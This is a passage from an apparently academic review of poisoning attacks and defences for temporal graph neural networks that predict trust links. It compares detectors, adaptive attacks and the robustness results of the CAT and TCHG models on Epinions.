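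The same paper reports that LoReTTA evaded four anomaly detectors, which flag unusual edges in a stream, because none had both precision and recall above 0.7. F-FADE failed this demanding standard on Wikipedia, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.15 to 0.30, but a platform could still have used it to delete up to 30% of the false edges with almost no harm to genuine ones. On UCI, AnoEdge-G found 84% of the false edges in one variant, and 65% of the edges it flagged were false. However, each detector's cut-off was chosen using knowledge of which edges were false, so a real platform might do worse.

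### Why the attacker should know the defence

T-Spear adds the edges that its surrogate scores lowest, and T-Shield removes the edges that the victim scores lowest. A good result for T-Shield against T-Spear shows that the filter catches edges chosen without accounting for a filter. An adaptive attacker would instead look for the most harmful edges that the filter doesn't remove.

A rough calculation shows how much such an attacker could gain against T-Shield. As explained earlier, a false edge's initial pull on the classifier's output is 1 minus its score. An edge that survives a threshold of $\tau$ scores at least $\tau$, so its pull is at most $1-\tau$. On Wikipedia, where the threshold ends at 0.9, the maximum pull is 0.10, compared with 0.95 for an edge that scores 0.05. The filter would restrict even an informed attacker, but it would also discard every genuine edge that scores below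 0.9. On Bitcoin-OTC, where the threshold ends at 0.1, the maximum is 0.90, so the attacker would lose almost no pull by avoiding the filter.

The attacker can also influence the scores, so the limit is not firm. If the attacker repeats the same false interaction, the model might learn to predict it. By the time the threshold rises, those edges could look like a long-standing relationship.

TrustGuard's weighting could help an informed attacker. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that five honest users rate Ana +1 and five colluders rate her −1, so her plain average is zero. If the honest raters have a similarity of 0.6 to Ana and the colluders 0.7, each honest rating gets a share of 0.092 and each false one 0.108. With a threshold of 0.1, TrustGuard would discard all the honest ratings and keep all the false ones, and Ana's average would fall to −1. Colluders could try to cause this by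 first trading with Ana's partners.

An attacker could also get around the defence by adding false ratings during Ana's quiet periods. The weights of the ratings she receives in a snapshot always add up to 1, so a lone rating gets a weight of 1 however dissimilar the rater is, although TrustGuard's later layer might give that snapshot less weight. Quiet periods are common on Bitcoin-OTC, where the average user has about 12 ratings, given and received, spread over ten snapshots. The TrustGuard and DGTEN experiments tested neither tactic.

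Research on static graphs has shown that tests without informed attackers can be misleading. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues designed attacks specifically for seven popular defences, including GNNGuard and an SVD defence, on which the cosine filter and SVD method above are modelled. Against these attacks, most of the seven were little or no better than an undefended model. The paper recommends custom adaptive attacks as the standard test.

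Practice has changed only partly since then. In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues still planned each attack on one fixed surrogate instead of the defence under test, and *RGDM* relies on Metattack. The CAT paper includes an adaptive attack, the cross-context bridging attack, while Liao and colleagues leave stronger adaptive and collusive attacks on their model, TCHG, to future work. Some researchers avoid the problem with certificates, proofs that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. A certificate holds even if the attacker knows the defence, but only for the types and number of changes the proof covers.

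### CAT's robustness in a second test

TCHG builds a kind of defence into its message passing. It estimates each user's reliability $r$ from their past trust links, ratings and length of activity, and multiplies their messages by a gate:

$$g=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-0.45}{0.20}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A user with a reliability of 0.8 has a gate of 0.85, and one with 0.2 has a gate of 0.22. Other parts of the model adjust a message's strength according to how normal the users' rating behaviour seems, and its form according to the context. The gate helps only if attackers have worse records than honest users, so it is probably weaker against hijacked accounts with a long history.

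Liao and colleagues poisoned TCHG and CAT on the same version of Epinions as in the CAT paper, at the same four rates, and again averaged five runs. The last two columns compare CAT's maximum drops in MRR on the 70% split in the two papers:

| Users | Attack | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Drop in retest | Drop in CAT paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Trust-oriented | 0.6028 | 0.5862 | 0.5868 | 0.5849 | 0.5863 | 2.97% | 0.95% |
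| Observed | GNN-oriented | 0.6028 | 0.5871 | 0.5893 | 0.5882 | 0.5875 | 2.60% | 3.39% |
| Unobserved | Trust-oriented | 0.4049 | 0.3552 | 0.3204 | 0.2935 | 0.3117 | 27.51% | 4.63% |
| Unobserved | GNN-oriented | 0.4049 | 0.3686 | 0.3720 | 0.3699 | 0.3687 | 8.97% | 5.49% |

For unobserved users, the mean drop under the trust-oriented attack rose from 3.75% to 20.9% in the retest, about a sixfold increase. Because these are means, the difference does not come from one bad score. The retest also contradicts the CAT paper's conclusion that CAT resists trust-oriented attacks better than GNN-oriented ones. CAT's maximum drop was larger under the trust-oriented attack for both groups of users, on both the 70% and 80% splits.

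Several explanations can be ruled out. The two papers list the same numbers of users, links and ratings, and use the same formula for the maximum drop. Their clean scores on this split differ by less than 1%, so the retest did not start from a badly trained copy of CAT. Variation between training runs is also an unlikely cause, because the two papers' scores at the 15% rate differ by 0.098, more than ten times the variation I would expect from the T-Spear experiments in an average of five runs.

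The difference most likely comes from the attack itself. Liao and colleagues describe colluders who "modify trust relations associated with target users", while the original attack added links. They do not specify the number of victims, whether the false links expressed trust or distrust, or what dates they gave those links. If the victims in the retest included people with no genuine links in the training data, everything the model learned about those people from trust links would be false, which would explain why unobserved users suffered so much more than observed ones. The original attack may also have been unusually mild, since its false links seem to have been ordinary trust links.

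The two experiments may also have poisoned data from different periods. The original poisoned both training and validation data, whereas the retest is described only as poisoning at the training stage. The retest's GNN-oriented attack is described as adding or removing links, but it is not identified as T-Spear, which only adds them.

The two papers may also have used different groups of unobserved users. CAT's clean AUC for these users was almost identical (0.8933 and 0.8920), but its average precision was 0.9527 in the first paper and 0.9321 in the second, so the two pools may have had different shares of true links. On the 80% split, CAT's clean MRR for unobserved users was 7% higher in the retest than in the original. A different set of users could make an attack look more or less harmful, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

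Another clue is that raising the poisoning rate from 5% to four times that level did little further harm to most of CAT's scores in the retest. In six of its eight series (two splits, two groups of users and two attacks), at least 83% of the maximum drop had already occurred at the 5% rate. The damage might level off early, but the same pattern would appear if the clean and poisoned runs differed in some way unrelated to the false links, such as in their training settings or data preparation. Running the poisoning program with a rate of zero would test this, because the score should then equal the clean one.

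Each group had built one of the models it compared, so neither was a neutral tester. A third group could settle most of these questions by running CAT's public code on both sets of false links, if Liao and colleagues release theirs. Until then, the 4.63% and the 27.51% are best treated as results for two different attacks with the same name.

CAT's advantage over Medley and TrustGuard is also uncertain for unobserved users, because the retest did not test those two models under attack. CAT's lowest score in the retest, 0.2935, is above both models' clean scores in the original paper, but its 27.51% loss is about twice the largest loss reported there for either model.

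### When the model that loses more still scores higher

TCHG and CAT also show that a model can lose a larger share of its score under attack and still have the higher absolute score. For observed users on the 70% split, the trust-oriented attack reduced TCHG's MRR by 11.56%, from 0.7171 to 0.6342. CAT's MRR fell by at most 2.97%, but TCHG scored higher at every rate.

A model with a clean score of $a$ that loses a share $d_a$ stays ahead of one with a clean score of $b$ that loses $d_b$ as long as

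$$a(1-d_a)>b(1-d_b)$$

At the 20% rate, CAT scored 0.5863, so TCHG could have lost 18.2% of its clean score before falling behind. The next table gives each model's lowest MRR and its maximum drop for both splits:

| Split | Users | Attack | CAT, lowest | TCHG, lowest | CAT, drop | TCHG, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Observed | Trust-oriented | 0.5849 | 0.6342 | 2.97% | 11.56% |
| 70% | Observed | GNN-oriented | 0.5871 | 0.6150 | 2.60% | 14.24% |
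| 70% | Unobserved | Trust-oriented | 0.2935 | 0.4275 | 27.51% | 10.32% |
| 70% | Unobserved | GNN-oriented | 0.3686 | 0.4060 | 8.97% | 14.83% |
| 80% | Observed | Trust-oriented | 0.6332 | 0.8492 | 6.30% | 3.62% |
| 80% | Observed | GNN-oriented | 0.6359 | 0.8387 | 5.90% | 4.81% |
| 80% | Unobserved | Trust-oriented | 0.3226 | 0.5608 | 24.66% | 20.09% |
| 80% | Unobserved | GNN-oriented | 0.3834 | 0.6283 | 10.46% | 10.47% |

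In all eight rows, TCHG's lowest score under attack was higher than CAT's score on clean data. Each model had the smaller relative drop in four rows, although one of CAT's four was nearly a tie.

The relative ranking also depends on the split. For observed users, CAT lost a smaller share than TCHG on the 70% split but a larger share on the 80% split, under both attacks. Liao and colleagues suggest that TCHG becomes more stable when it has more history to learn from. This fits the results for observed users, where TCHG's drop under the trust-oriented attack shrank from 11.56% on the 70% split to 3.62% on the 80% split. But for unobserved users, the drop roughly doubled, from 10.32% to 20.09%.

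Scores under attack matter most when choosing a model for a platform, and these results favour TCHG. The relative drop matters more for judging whether a design limits the damage and for guessing the effect of a larger attack. For observed users on the 70% split, TCHG's lead over CAT under the trust-oriented attack shrank from 0.114 on clean data to 0.048 at the 20% rate. If TCHG kept falling at the same average pace and CAT stayed level, CAT would overtake it at a rate of about 32%. This extrapolation is crude, but the result is close to the 30% rate at which other researchers tested T-Spear and LoReTTA.

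It is also unclear whether TCHG's gate protects it against poisoning. Removing the gate lowered MRR for observed users on clean data from 0.7171 to 0.5579, so the gate helps ordinary prediction, but Liao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on poisoned data. They did not test TCHG's uncertainty estimates on poisoned data either. On clean data, discarding the half of the candidate links with the highest uncertainty raised MRR for observed users to 0.9701. A platform could use these estimates to send doubtful cases to a human moderator, but poisoning might also produce low uncertainty estimates for false links.
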